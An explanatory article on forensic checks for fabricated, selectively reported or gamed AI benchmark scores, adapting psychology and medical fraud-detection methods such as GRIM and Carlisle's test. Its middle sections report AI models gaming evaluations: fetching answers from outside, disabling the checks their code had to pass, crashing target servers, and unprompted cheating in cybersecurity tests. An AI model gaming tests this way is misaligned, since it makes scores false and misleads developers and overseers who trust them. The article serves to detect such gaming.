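# Forensic methods for detecting fabricated or gamed AI benchmark claims

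## What a benchmark claim is made of and how it can be false

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare methods, and journalists, buyers and regulators take them as evidence of what a model can do. A benchmark claim is the statement that a named model reached a given score on a given test. Forensic methods check such claims from outside by looking for inconsistencies in the claim and the evidence behind it. Many of these methods come from psychology and medicine, where researchers developed them to find impossible averages and implausible data in published papers.

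*An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025), the field's first textbook, describes forensic metascience as the use of digital tools, statistics or human attention to assess whether the empirical features of a scientific statement are consistent. An analysis presents one or more observations about a paper's numbers, images or text in order to adjust how far readers trust the paper. Heathers, who helped invent several of the techniques, writes that it is not designed to "find fraud", though it sometimes does, and those cases attract the most attention. Motulsky's *Book Review*, a column on the textbook, repeats the warning that an inconsistency does not by itself prove misconduct. Medical reviewers apply a similar caution when they use INSPECT-SR, a tool for judging whether randomised trials are trustworthy.

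A flag is a result of a forensic check that needs explaining; it is not a finding of misconduct. A false positive is a flag on an honest and correct claim. The power of a check is the probability that it raises a flag when the problem it is designed to detect is present.

### One score, from question to headline

When Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick in 2025, it reported a score of 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each question is a benchmark item, which is a single question or task in a test set, with a rule for marking the answer.

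Many test sets are public and developers train models on text from the web, so benchmark items, or close variants of them, can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that readers of the score assume it worked out. The usual defence is a held-out set, whose owners keep the items private so that developers can't train on them or tune to them. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that holding items out closes only one of five routes by which answers leak. A medical question can stay secret while the case report behind it is in the training data. A forecasting question can be new although the event it asks about happened before training ended. New word problems can follow a template so familiar that a model fails once someone changes the names and numbers. A model with web access can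 also look the answer up during the test, which is a fault of the run rather than of training.

Held-out sets also require trust in whoever holds them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with money from OpenAI. The two organisations did not disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to rule that out.

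Next the model answers the items in a run, which is one complete pass through the benchmark under fixed settings. The evaluation setup is everything besides the model that affects the score: prompts, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts and grader. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives examples of how much the setup matters. Different prompts and sampling settings moved one open model's score between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, though chance alone could explain that spread on so short a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On another benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between two programming interfaces to the same model.

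Many honest errors enter at this step. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut answers short or returned error messages, which a careless evaluator would mark as wrong. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. Substitution, in which a developer tests one model and releases another, is less innocent. Reflection 70B, an open model from 2024, raised this suspicion when outside testers failed to reproduce its announced scores.

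A grader then marks the answers. For GPQA Diamond, a short program picks out the chosen letter; coding benchmarks run the model's code against tests; other benchmarks use a second AI model as the grader. A grader exploit is a way to earn a correct mark without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes cases found in old logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some models had fetched a later version of the software they were supposed to repair. Others had switched off the checks their code had to pass, or crashed a server they were supposed to break into. A sealed test environment is needed to prevent the first exploit, which brings in the answer from outside. The other two exploit the scoring, so they call for a better grader. Known cases made up at least 0.3% of logs on one security benchmark and 4.8% on another.

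The problem can be more serious than those percentages may suggest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR scored the same runs under three marking rules. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were excluded, the last with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

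Averaging the marks gives a single score. The stored answer and mark for each item form the per-item record, which developers often do not publish. For a proportion p of correct answers on n items, the standard error from the choice of items is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 3.3 percentage points for Meta's score of 69.8% on 198 items. No single complete run can produce that score, because 138 correct answers give 69.7% and 139 give 70.2%. This mismatch is a flag, but it almost certainly has an innocent explanation, since four runs with a total of 553 correct answers out of 792 average 69.8%.

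The two kinds of falsehood at this step are fabrication and selective reporting. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, follows the usual distinction between fabrication, which creates fake data, and falsification, which alters real data. For benchmarks, "fabrication" can cover both, meaning the reporting of a score that no run produced, whether someone invents the total or edits the individual marks behind it. Selective reporting is publishing the best of several models, runs, benchmarks or setups without disclosing the rest, even though every published number may be true. *GardenBench* (2026) describes the most common form, in which developers publish the benchmarks that suit their models and leave out the weaker results. Readers also get little help in spotting a lucky result. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark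 articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A leaderboard then places the score beside others. Some leaderboards rank models by votes instead of fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some developers test in private and publish only their best result, and it did not guarantee that the ranked version matched the one the public could use. (Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.) Voting is also vulnerable to astroturfing, coordinated activity that imitates spontaneous support or criticism from many unconnected people. Astroturfing is usually done with sybil accounts,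 which a single party controls and presents as different people.

The last step is publicity. Branford and Kraft say a top score brings praise, downloads, citations and institutional trust. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the claim combined selective reporting with something close to substitution, though all of its numbers could still be real measurements.

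### How often the numbers are wrong

Maverick's published GPQA Diamond score is consistent with independent testing. Epoch AI ran the benchmark on eight leading models, one per developer, and compared its results with the published scores. It measured 67% for Maverick, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so Meta's figure is one standard error higher. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

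That is useful evidence against large inventions by well-known developers on a closely watched test, but weaker evidence against small ones. Under its own assumptions and with Maverick's standard error, the comparison would flag a three-point inflation less than one time in five. Seven of the eight figures came from the developers, and six of those seven are higher than Epoch AI's, though the average gap is only about one point and could be due to chance. A more basic limit applies to any independent reproduction, meaning a new run of the evaluation by people with no stake in the result. A model that has memorised the questions will do just as well in that run as it did in its developer's. Agreement between the two runs is therefore evidence against fabrication and substitution, but almost none against contamination.

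### Lists of questionable practices

Outright invention takes up little room in the existing catalogues of bad practice, which deal mostly with omissions. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon's reading they could not tell which to cite. They name five recurrent failures:

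- harness drift: results on one benchmark come from different scaffolds that nobody identifies;
- silent subsetting: the evaluator runs some of the items and reports the result as if for all;
- decoding underspecification: the paper omits sampling details, such as the limit on answer length;
- cost invisibility: readers cannot tell one attempt from the best of a thousand;
- grader opacity: the authors describe the grader without fixing its version.

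They scored each paper's disclosure from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agent benchmarks, which test models that use tools over many steps, averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older static tests. None of the eight reported the cost of its runs. One person did all the scoring in a single pass. Angulo and colleagues used two outside coders on a larger set and found similar gaps. Of 38 documents, 13% fully reported the setup and number of attempts, and none addressed all five leakage routes. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the percentages are rough. A blog post, *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, describes another practice, in which developers delete test cases they consider unfair.

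Most of these omissions could be made in good faith. A full run of a large agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, which is reason enough to run only a subset. But the same omissions would also hide a deliberate choice of the best result, and a reader usually cannot tell which happened from the published paper alone.

### What differs from trials and surveys

Nobody can repeat a drug trial on the same patients, so investigators of suspect medical research have had to work from published tables. A benchmark claim is much easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can give it the same 198 questions again. This advantage fades with time because companies silently redirect a model's name to a newer version, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out.

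Outsiders cannot repeat the training, because it is expensive and developers treat its details as trade secrets. Contamination therefore happens in the part of the process that outsiders see least. Public test sets make this worse because a model can be trained on the answers. Medicine has no close parallel, since a patient cannot improve a blood test result by reading the answers beforehand. A model variant also costs far less than a drug trial. Drug companies do not run 27 trials in a season and publish one, and trial registries exist partly to expose selective publication on a smaller scale.

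Survey fraud requires a person who decides to deceive, but an AI model can cheat on a benchmark by itself, so a developer can sincerely publish a false score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The report uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. Research misconduct by models will also become a problem as they take over the work of running experiments. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) tests models in the role of scientist for data fabrication, selective reporting and ten other faults, and found the lowest average integrity scores for overfitting experiments.

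### Five levels of access

Which of these failures an outsider can detect depends on what the outsider can see. It helps to distinguish five levels:

1. Published numbers only: scores, sample sizes, rankings and the developer's own documents.
2. Per-item records, which for agents should include the full transcript of each attempt.
3. Queries to the model, usually through a company's paid interface.
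4. Weights, the numerical values that training produces. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, where no company can quietly swap it.
5. Training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses finer categories, with separate entries for fine-tuning and for a model's internal activity. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers mostly work with queries, and competition is making companies more secretive about data and design. Companies have some reason for this secrecy, because even query access can help a rival copy a model or extract its training data, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes. The same paper raises the possibility of auditors accepting less access in return for more data and computing power.

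A higher level does not always include the lower ones. Many developers release weights but no per-item records, so an outsider can produce new records but cannot see what happened in the run behind the published score.

| Failure | Lowest level for a flag | What the check looks for | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1. Published numbers | Scores that no whole number of correct answers can give | Original per-item records and a new run |
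| Selective reporting | 1. Published numbers | A lead no larger than luck in picking the best variant could give | A complete log of runs, including unpublished ones |
| Contamination | 3. Queries | Better results on public items than on a clean control | A search of the training data |
| Grader exploit | 2. Per-item records | Transcripts in which the model bypasses the task | Reading the transcripts and marking again |
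| Substitution | 3. Queries | Answers unlike those behind the published score | Weights, together with the original records |
| Faked community support | 1. Published numbers | Sudden bursts of votes or downloads | The platform's account and vote logs |
| Honest error | 1. Published numbers | Totals that do not add up | Code, per-item records and a new run |

A clean control is a baseline set of comparable items that the model has certainly not seen. The second column gives the lowest level at which a check can be applied, though its power there can be very low. For example, arithmetic on published numbers can detect an invented score only if that score is mathematically impossible.

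A flag is especially far from proof when the suspected problem is selective reporting. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether a published lead is larger than hidden selection among variants could explain. If a lead fails the test, luck could explain it under the stated assumptions, but the paper does not claim that any developer tested variants in secret. A log of the unpublished runs would settle the question, but it lies outside all five levels, and only the developer, or sometimes the leaderboard operator, has it.

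## Checking whether published scores are arithmetically possible

A reader who has only a published score and the number of benchmark items can check whether any whole number of correct answers produces that score. Meta's 69.8% on GPQA Diamond fails this check if it came from a single run. Psychologists call the method GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

### GRIM and its relatives in psychology

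Psychology studies often collect whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 10. Their sum is a whole number too, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the number of people. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 7.12 for 16 people. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, sets out GRIM in four steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the sample size: 7.12 × 16 = 113.92.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 114.
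3. Divide by the sample size: 114 / 16 = 7.125.
4. Round to the reported number of decimals and compare: 7.13, where the paper has 7.12.

Whether 16 whole numbers can have a reported mean of 7.12 depends on how exact halves are rounded. A total of 114 gives 7.125, which becomes 7.13 if halves are rounded up, but some software rounds them to the nearest even digit, which gives 7.12. The next total down, 113, gives 7.06, so a mean of 7.10 would fail under any rounding rule. The *GRIM* function in the free software package scrutiny accepts halves rounded in either direction, so it would let 7.12 pass.

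*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) calls such near misses borderline failures and describes one from a trial with 40 cancer patients in each arm. The trial reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a self-esteem scale, but the nearest possible means were 5.675 and 5.775. A commenter on PubPeer, a site for discussing published research, called the values impossible. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.

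In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Of the 71 that contained means they could test, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, and three articles needed extensive corrections. Because a single article can report dozens of means, the share of means that were wrong could be far below half.

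Anaya's GRIMMER test extends the idea to standard deviations. Whole-number data allow only certain variances, and each variance is possible only with certain means. With five people, for example, a variance of 0.2 and a mean of 1.0 are each possible but cannot occur together. The check is simpler for benchmark items marked right or wrong, because the score alone determines the standard deviation and therefore the standard error of a single run. For Llama 4 Maverick's score of 67% on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI reports a standard error of 2.8 points, but a single run would give 3.3. Averaging repeated runs over the same questions lowers the standard error and could explain the difference.

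*Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, describes SPRITE, a program that rebuilds possible datasets from a mean, a standard deviation, a sample size and the range of the scale. It starts with random answers that have the right mean, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another until the standard deviation matches. The reported numbers are probably impossible if SPRITE finds no dataset, and possible but improbable if it finds only bizarre ones. SPRITE would suit benchmarks on which an AI judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. It adds nothing for pass-or-fail marks, because the number of correct answers already gives the whole dataset apart from its order.

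A fourth tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. Its developers used it to check about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers, and Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) summarise the results in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*. Half of the papers contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and in 12% the error might have changed the conclusion. Statcheck needs results in American Psychological Association format, which computer scientists rarely use, and few benchmark papers report significance tests.

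### Which benchmark scores are possible

A benchmark score is a mean of whole numbers when each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. For a benchmark with N items and an average over k complete runs, the possible scores are 100/(kN) percentage points apart. If a score is published to one decimal place, the check can rule it out only when the possible scores are more than 0.1 points apart, so kN must be below 1,000.

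The documentation for scrutiny gives a formula for the share of reported values that are impossible. For a percentage with d decimal places it becomes

max(0, 1 − kN / 10^(d+2)).

Runs play the role that questionnaire items play in the original formula. If someone invents a score by picking digits at random, this share is also the probability that the check will catch it.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between possible scores, one run | Possible one-decimal scores, one run | Possible one-decimal scores, average of four runs | Possible two-decimal scores, one run |
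|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.505 points | 20% | 79% | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.2 points | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.076 points | 100% | 100% | 13% |

On GPQA Diamond, a single run can produce only about one in five of the scores that can be written to one decimal place. Someone who invented single-run scores for three models would have less than a 1% chance of picking a possible score for all three.

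Readers can check SWE-bench Verified scores by eye. The benchmark has 500 items, so every possible score, written to one decimal place, ends in an even digit. Solving 381 problems gives 76.2% and solving 382 gives 76.4%, so a single complete run cannot score 76.3%.

The check cannot detect false scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, if they are rounded to one decimal place, because the test has enough items to make every such score possible. With two decimal places, most scores are impossible. For example, 1,218 correct answers give 92.34% and 1,219 give 92.42%, so the seven values in between cannot occur.

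### How ordinary practice defeats the check

The most common complication is averaging over several runs, which makes more scores possible. Two runs of SWE-bench Verified with 763 correct answers out of 1,000 average 76.3%, and with two or more runs every one-decimal score on that benchmark is possible. On GPQA Diamond, a few scores remain impossible even with five runs. No average of one, two or three complete runs gives Maverick's 69.8% on that benchmark, so if Meta ran the full set and marked each answer right or wrong, it must have averaged at least four runs.

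Developers often leave out the number of runs, which is a bigger problem than the power the test loses when scores are averaged. Suppose a developer honestly averages four runs of GPQA Diamond and an outsider tests the result as if it came from one. The score will fail about three times in four, because it matches a single-run score only when the total number of correct answers is divisible by four. A score with random digits fails about four times in five, so failing the single-run test is almost no help in telling an invented score from an undisclosed average. It is better to test for one run, then two, then three, and so on, and report the smallest number of runs that fits the score.

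Psychologists have made the same mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, applied GRIM as if each participant had given one rating, and several means looked impossible. The experimenters, Wisman and Shrira, replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings. The right divisor was therefore two or three times the number of participants, which made some of those means possible.

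If a developer runs a model 64 times and takes a majority vote, counting only the most common answer to each question, each question gets a single mark and the possible scores are again 100/N points apart. Averaging the runs instead would allow scores that are closer together.

Leaving out questions changes N, and therefore which scores are possible. On the 477 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI once ran, solving 364 would give 76.3%. On GPQA Diamond, 134 correct answers out of 192 give 69.8%, so a single run with six questions missing would also explain Meta's figure. An odd last digit in a SWE-bench Verified score is therefore an easy sign to check for that a developer may have left out problems without saying so.

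Partial credit narrows the gaps as well. With half marks, 381.5 points out of 500 gives 76.3%. If the grader can award any fraction, such as the share of software tests that a program passes, there are no fixed gaps, so a GRIM failure is not evidence that the score is wrong.

Averages across subjects are harder to check. On a benchmark with 100 chemistry questions and 150 physics questions, the possible scores for all 250 questions together are 0.4 points apart. If the developer instead averages the two subject scores, the gap shrinks to about 0.17 points. With dozens of subjects of different sizes, practically every printed score is possible. The subject scores themselves are easier to check because each is based on fewer questions.

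A trailing zero can determine whether a reported score is possible. A single run of GPQA Diamond can give 70%, if 138 or 139 answers are correct, but not 70.0%. If a table drops trailing zeros, the reader can't tell which of the two to test.

### Checking several scores together

Published scores computed from the same answers must be consistent with one another. Suppose a benchmark has 150 easy items and 50 hard ones, and a developer reports 90.0% on the easy items, 52.0% on the hard ones and 80.0% overall. Each score is possible alone, as 135 of 150, 26 of 50 and 160 of 200. But 135 and 26 add up to 161, which would make the overall score 80.5%.

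Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, present a free software package that automates this kind of check for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as diseased and healthy. When there are two classes, a confusion matrix holds the results in four counts: true positives (tp), false negatives (fn), true negatives (tn) and false positives (fp). If the test set has p positive and n negative cases, then tp and tn determine the other two counts. Authors rarely print the matrix, but they do print scores calculated from it:

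- accuracy = (tp + tn) / (p + n)
- sensitivity = tp / p
- specificity = tn / n
- F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

The package searches for a pair of counts, true positives and true negatives, that gives all the published scores after rounding. The developers' example has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, which allows 101,101 pairs. A classifier with 81 true positives and 850 true negatives has an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894, and the package reports that these scores are consistent. If the accuracy is changed to 0.8474, no pair gives all three scores.

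GRIM alone would have rejected 0.8474, since 932 correct answers out of 1,100 give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482. GRIM accepts 0.8473, but checking the scores together rules it out. A sensitivity of 0.81 requires 81 true positives, so the other 851 correct answers must be true negatives, and F1 would then be 0.4909 instead of 0.4894.

Trying every pair is slow on large test sets. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a faster method. For each possible value of tp, it calculates the range of tn that would produce each score, then checks whether these ranges share a whole number. This takes 101 steps in the example, and the method can handle test sets with millions of cases.

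Cross-validation needs a different approach. Researchers with little data often divide it into, say, five parts called folds, test on each fold after training on the other four, and average the five scores. Every fold then has its own unknown tp and tn. With about ten positive and ten negative cases per fold there are already some 10 billion combinations. Fazekas and Kovács therefore write the published averages as inequalities. For sensitivity, with k folds and a rounding error of at most ε, the condition is

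reported value − ε ≤ (1/k) × (tp₁/p₁ + … + tpₖ/pₖ) ≤ reported value + ε.

They then use integer programming, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy such conditions or showing that none exist. It works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, but not for F1, which is not a linear function of the counts. The check is stronger if authors also publish the scores for their best and worst folds.

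### What these checks have found

Kovács and Fazekas first applied the approach to software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most researchers in the field test on the same 20 images. Each photograph shows a bright disc on a dark background that makes up about 30% of the pixels. Any program can tell that the background contains no vessels, so counting those pixels raises accuracy and specificity. Few papers stated whether their scores included the background. Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores from 100 papers under each assumption. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, and every other score fitted exactly one. Most of the papers had ranked methods by scores that were not comparable, even though the images were the same.

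The second case concerns predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The public dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative records, and several teams reported nearly perfect predictions. Another group rebuilt the methods of 11 papers and could not reproduce the results. It concluded that the original teams had probably generated artificial positive records before dividing the data into folds, so near-copies of the test cases ended up in the training data.

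Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion about one of these papers from its published accuracy of 0.9447, sensitivity of 0.9139 and specificity of 0.9733. None of the 918 ways to distribute the original records over five folds can produce those scores. The paper mentioned increasing the positive records to 244, and with that number the program found a fit on the 962nd of 2.6 million possible layouts. That fit is weak evidence by itself, because it puts one positive record in one fold and 100 in another, which a random split would almost never do. The totals across all folds support the explanation much better, since correctly classifying 223 of 244 positive records and 255 of 262 negative ones gives all three scores to the fourth decimal.

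Fazekas and Kovács also looked at ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a handful, possibly typing errors. The remaining two had more serious problems. One reported accuracies higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. (For the same reason, a benchmark's overall score can't be higher than its best subject score.) The other paper used an unusual weighting that made sensitivity equal to accuracy. Once Fazekas and Kovács allowed for the weighting, the inconsistencies disappeared, though the scores still did not mean what readers would assume.

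In a broader audit, Shepperd and colleagues checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. They used DConfusion, an older tool by Bowes, Hall and Gray that reconstructs a confusion matrix from partial results. Of 2,456 results, 262 broke at least one consistency rule, for example because a score lay outside its possible range or implied a different share of defective components from the one stated. Another 715 lacked the details needed for a check, so about 15% of the checkable results were inconsistent. Twenty-two of the 49 papers had demonstrable errors. Sixteen had inconsistent confusion matrices and seven reported many significance tests without tightening the threshold, with one paper in both groups.

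These figures may be too high or too low. Kovács and Fazekas criticise DConfusion for ignoring averaging over folds, which can cause false alarms. Shepperd and colleagues tolerated differences of at least 0.05 between recalculated and published values, so they would have missed small errors. They also took their papers from an existing review, so the sample is a poor guide to machine learning in general.

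In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a larger, random sample from the same field. They counted 427 problems in 101 papers from 2019 to 2023, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. Most were weaknesses in design and reporting, such as missing code (82 papers) or metrics known to mislead (68 papers). The auditors did not check whether the confusion matrices were consistent, so their results can't show whether arithmetic errors have become rarer since the 2019 audit. Both audits counted papers with uncorrected significance tests, finding them in 7 of the 13 papers that used significance tests in the earlier sample and 18 of 46 in the later one. The samples are too small to call that an improvement. Destefanis and colleagues recommend that authors publish all their confusion matrices,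 which would make reconstruction unnecessary.

None of this work dealt with language models. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a plan for a wider audit with mlscorecheck that excludes studies of generative models. The package could still be used on some language model benchmarks, such as tests of whether a safety filter recognises harmful requests, if developers publish the number of cases in each class. The plan sensibly puts papers that give too little information in a separate category, so they are not counted as consistent.

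### What a failed check proves

Fazekas and Kovács stress that their checks are numerical, not statistical, so chance cannot cause a false alarm. If a check fails, either the published scores or the assumptions about the experiment must be wrong. They call this evidence certain. The arithmetic is certain, but the assumptions usually come from an outsider's reading of an incomplete description, and a misreading can produce a false positive. Anyone reporting a failed check should therefore state the assumptions, for example: "76.3% is impossible for one run of all 500 problems, each marked pass or fail." The developer can then respond by stating the number of runs and problems.

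An impossible score can come from a real measurement. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 papers produced by AI research systems, one of which reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a sum of squared lengths and presented it as the benchmark score. That paper's comparisons were otherwise coherent, so a reviewer who judged only the argument would have found nothing wrong.

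Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. The checks can catch someone who invents a percentage directly, but someone who decides that a model solved 382 of 500 problems and reports 76.4% will pass them all. Inventing a consistent set of scores is hardly more work, since anyone can make up a confusion matrix and calculate accuracy, sensitivity and F1 from it. The checks also can't detect contamination, grader exploits, substitution or the selective reporting of complete runs, because in each case the model really did receive the marks that make up the score.

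## Looking for patterns that real experiments rarely produce

A score can be arithmetically possible and still be improbable. Real measurements scatter by chance, and people who invent numbers tend to make them too regular. Several forensic checks compare the scatter in reported numbers with the scatter an honest experiment would produce. Unlike GRIM, these checks can flag honest results by chance, so the investigator has to choose a false-positive rate.

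### First and last digits

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns. The probability that a number starts with d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. A town that grows at a steady rate must double to get from 1,000 people to 2,000 but grow only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so its population starts with 1 for much longer than it starts with 9. Auditors use the law to screen accounts, because invented amounts often have too few low first digits.

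Benford's law doesn't work for benchmark scores. If ten models score between 60% and 95%, every score starts with 6, 7, 8 or 9, digits that the law expects only 22% of the time. A table of real scores would therefore fail the test as badly as a table of invented ones. The law would better suit quantities that can range from tens to tens of thousands, such as the number of words a model writes per item or the cost of each attempt.

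Last-digit tests work because people who make up numbers favour some digits and avoid others. When someone measures a quantity finely compared with how much it varies, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time. For benchmark scores, this holds only if the benchmark has enough items. Every possible single-run score on GPQA Diamond from 65.2% to 74.7%, for example, ends in 2 or 7, so an investigator should compare the reported digits with those of the possible scores. The test is also weak on small tables. Among 100 scores, each digit should appear ten times, give or take three, so only a strong preference would stand out.

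Suspicious data sometimes lack a digit preference that real data have. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, examined a study by the psychologist Dirk Smeesters that asked people how much they would pay for two T-shirts. In comparable studies, people favored round prices, so usually far more than 20% of answers were multiples of five. In Smeesters's data the share was about 20%, as it would be if the last digits were random.

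### Results that are too alike

The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test for the baseline table of a clinical trial, which lists characteristics such as the average age and weight of each group before treatment starts. Because the researchers assign patients at random, any baseline difference between the groups is due to chance, so each p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Carlisle combines a trial's p-values into one. A combined value at one extreme means that the groups differ too much, and a value at the other means that they are too alike. According to *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (Senn, 2017), Carlisle calculated each p-value by three methods and kept the one closest to 0.5, which favours the trial's authors.

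Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). Of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, 43% had a p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with 15.2% of the others. Chance alone should put 10% of trials in that range, which would account for about 500 of the 763 unretracted trials found there. At a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test still flagged 82 unretracted trials but only eight of the 72 retracted ones, seven of them by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Carlisle also lists innocent causes of extreme p-values, including typing errors and correlated variables. Tall patients tend to be heavy, for instance, so a chance difference in height usually comes with a difference in weight, and a method that treats the two as independent counts one chance difference twice.

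The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* credits the test with the retraction of 183 papers by Fujii. The test may work less well on people who know about it. Retraction Watch (2017) quotes an editorial as saying it would be "quite easy" to produce false data that pass. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that access to data on individual patients increased detection.

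Simonsohn's method looks for standard deviations that are too similar. In an experiment by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for a stranger. The group averages ran from about 40 to 86 grams, but the standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Simonsohn proceeded as follows:

1. Measure how alike the standard deviations are by taking their own standard deviation, 0.54.
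2. Simulate the experiment 100,000 times, giving all three groups the same true standard deviation.
3. Count the simulations with standard deviations at least as alike as the published ones.

Only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations as similar as the reported ones. For all three experiments in the paper together, the figure was 15 in 100,000. Assuming that every group has the same true standard deviation favours the authors, because groups whose true standard deviations differ would produce such similar ones even less often. Simonsohn also found that other researchers who ran similar experiments got much more varied standard deviations. In a related test of Smeesters's work, only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages as similar as the reported ones. Both psychologists resigned after their universities investigated.

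Too little noise has an innocent, or at least less damning, explanation when it helps the author's argument. Gregor Mendel's pea data fit the predicted ratios so closely that the chance of a fit that good is about 7 in 100,000. In *Fake Data*, Simonsohn (2014) explains why this is weaker evidence against Mendel than the same anomaly is against Smeesters. Mendel could have repeated experiments that missed the predicted ratio, and such selective reporting brings results closer to the theory. Smeesters needed the high and low groups to differ, but his argument gained nothing from the low groups being similar to each other.

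The same reasoning applies to benchmark tables. A developer who wants scores to rise smoothly with model size can rerun the models that break the trend, so a very smooth trend could come from selection among real runs. Gains can also be suspiciously uniform. Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn writes, describes a psychology paper whose test statistics were so stable across 12 studies that none of 100,000 simulations matched them. A similar benchmark result would be a new method that gains almost exactly two points on each of a dozen small tests. If the old and new models get different marks on 40 GPQA Diamond questions, the gain on that test has a standard error of about three points, so a dozen such gains should vary a good deal.

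### How much repeated runs should vary

Repeated runs are the nearest thing benchmarks have to random assignment. Suppose a model answers the same N items several times under the same settings, with probability pᵢ of getting item i right. If chance acts on each item separately, the variance of the score from run to run is

(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = [p(1 − p) − V] / N,

where p is the mean accuracy and V is the variance of pᵢ across items. V can't be negative, so the variance is at most p(1 − p)/N. It reaches that limit only if the model has the same chance on every item. Real models nearly always get some questions right and others wrong, which makes V large and the spread small. The table shows this for a model that averages 70% on 198 items.

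| How the model answers | Expected standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| 70% chance on every item | 3.3 points |
| 60% of items always right, 20% always wrong, 20% even chance | 1.6 points |
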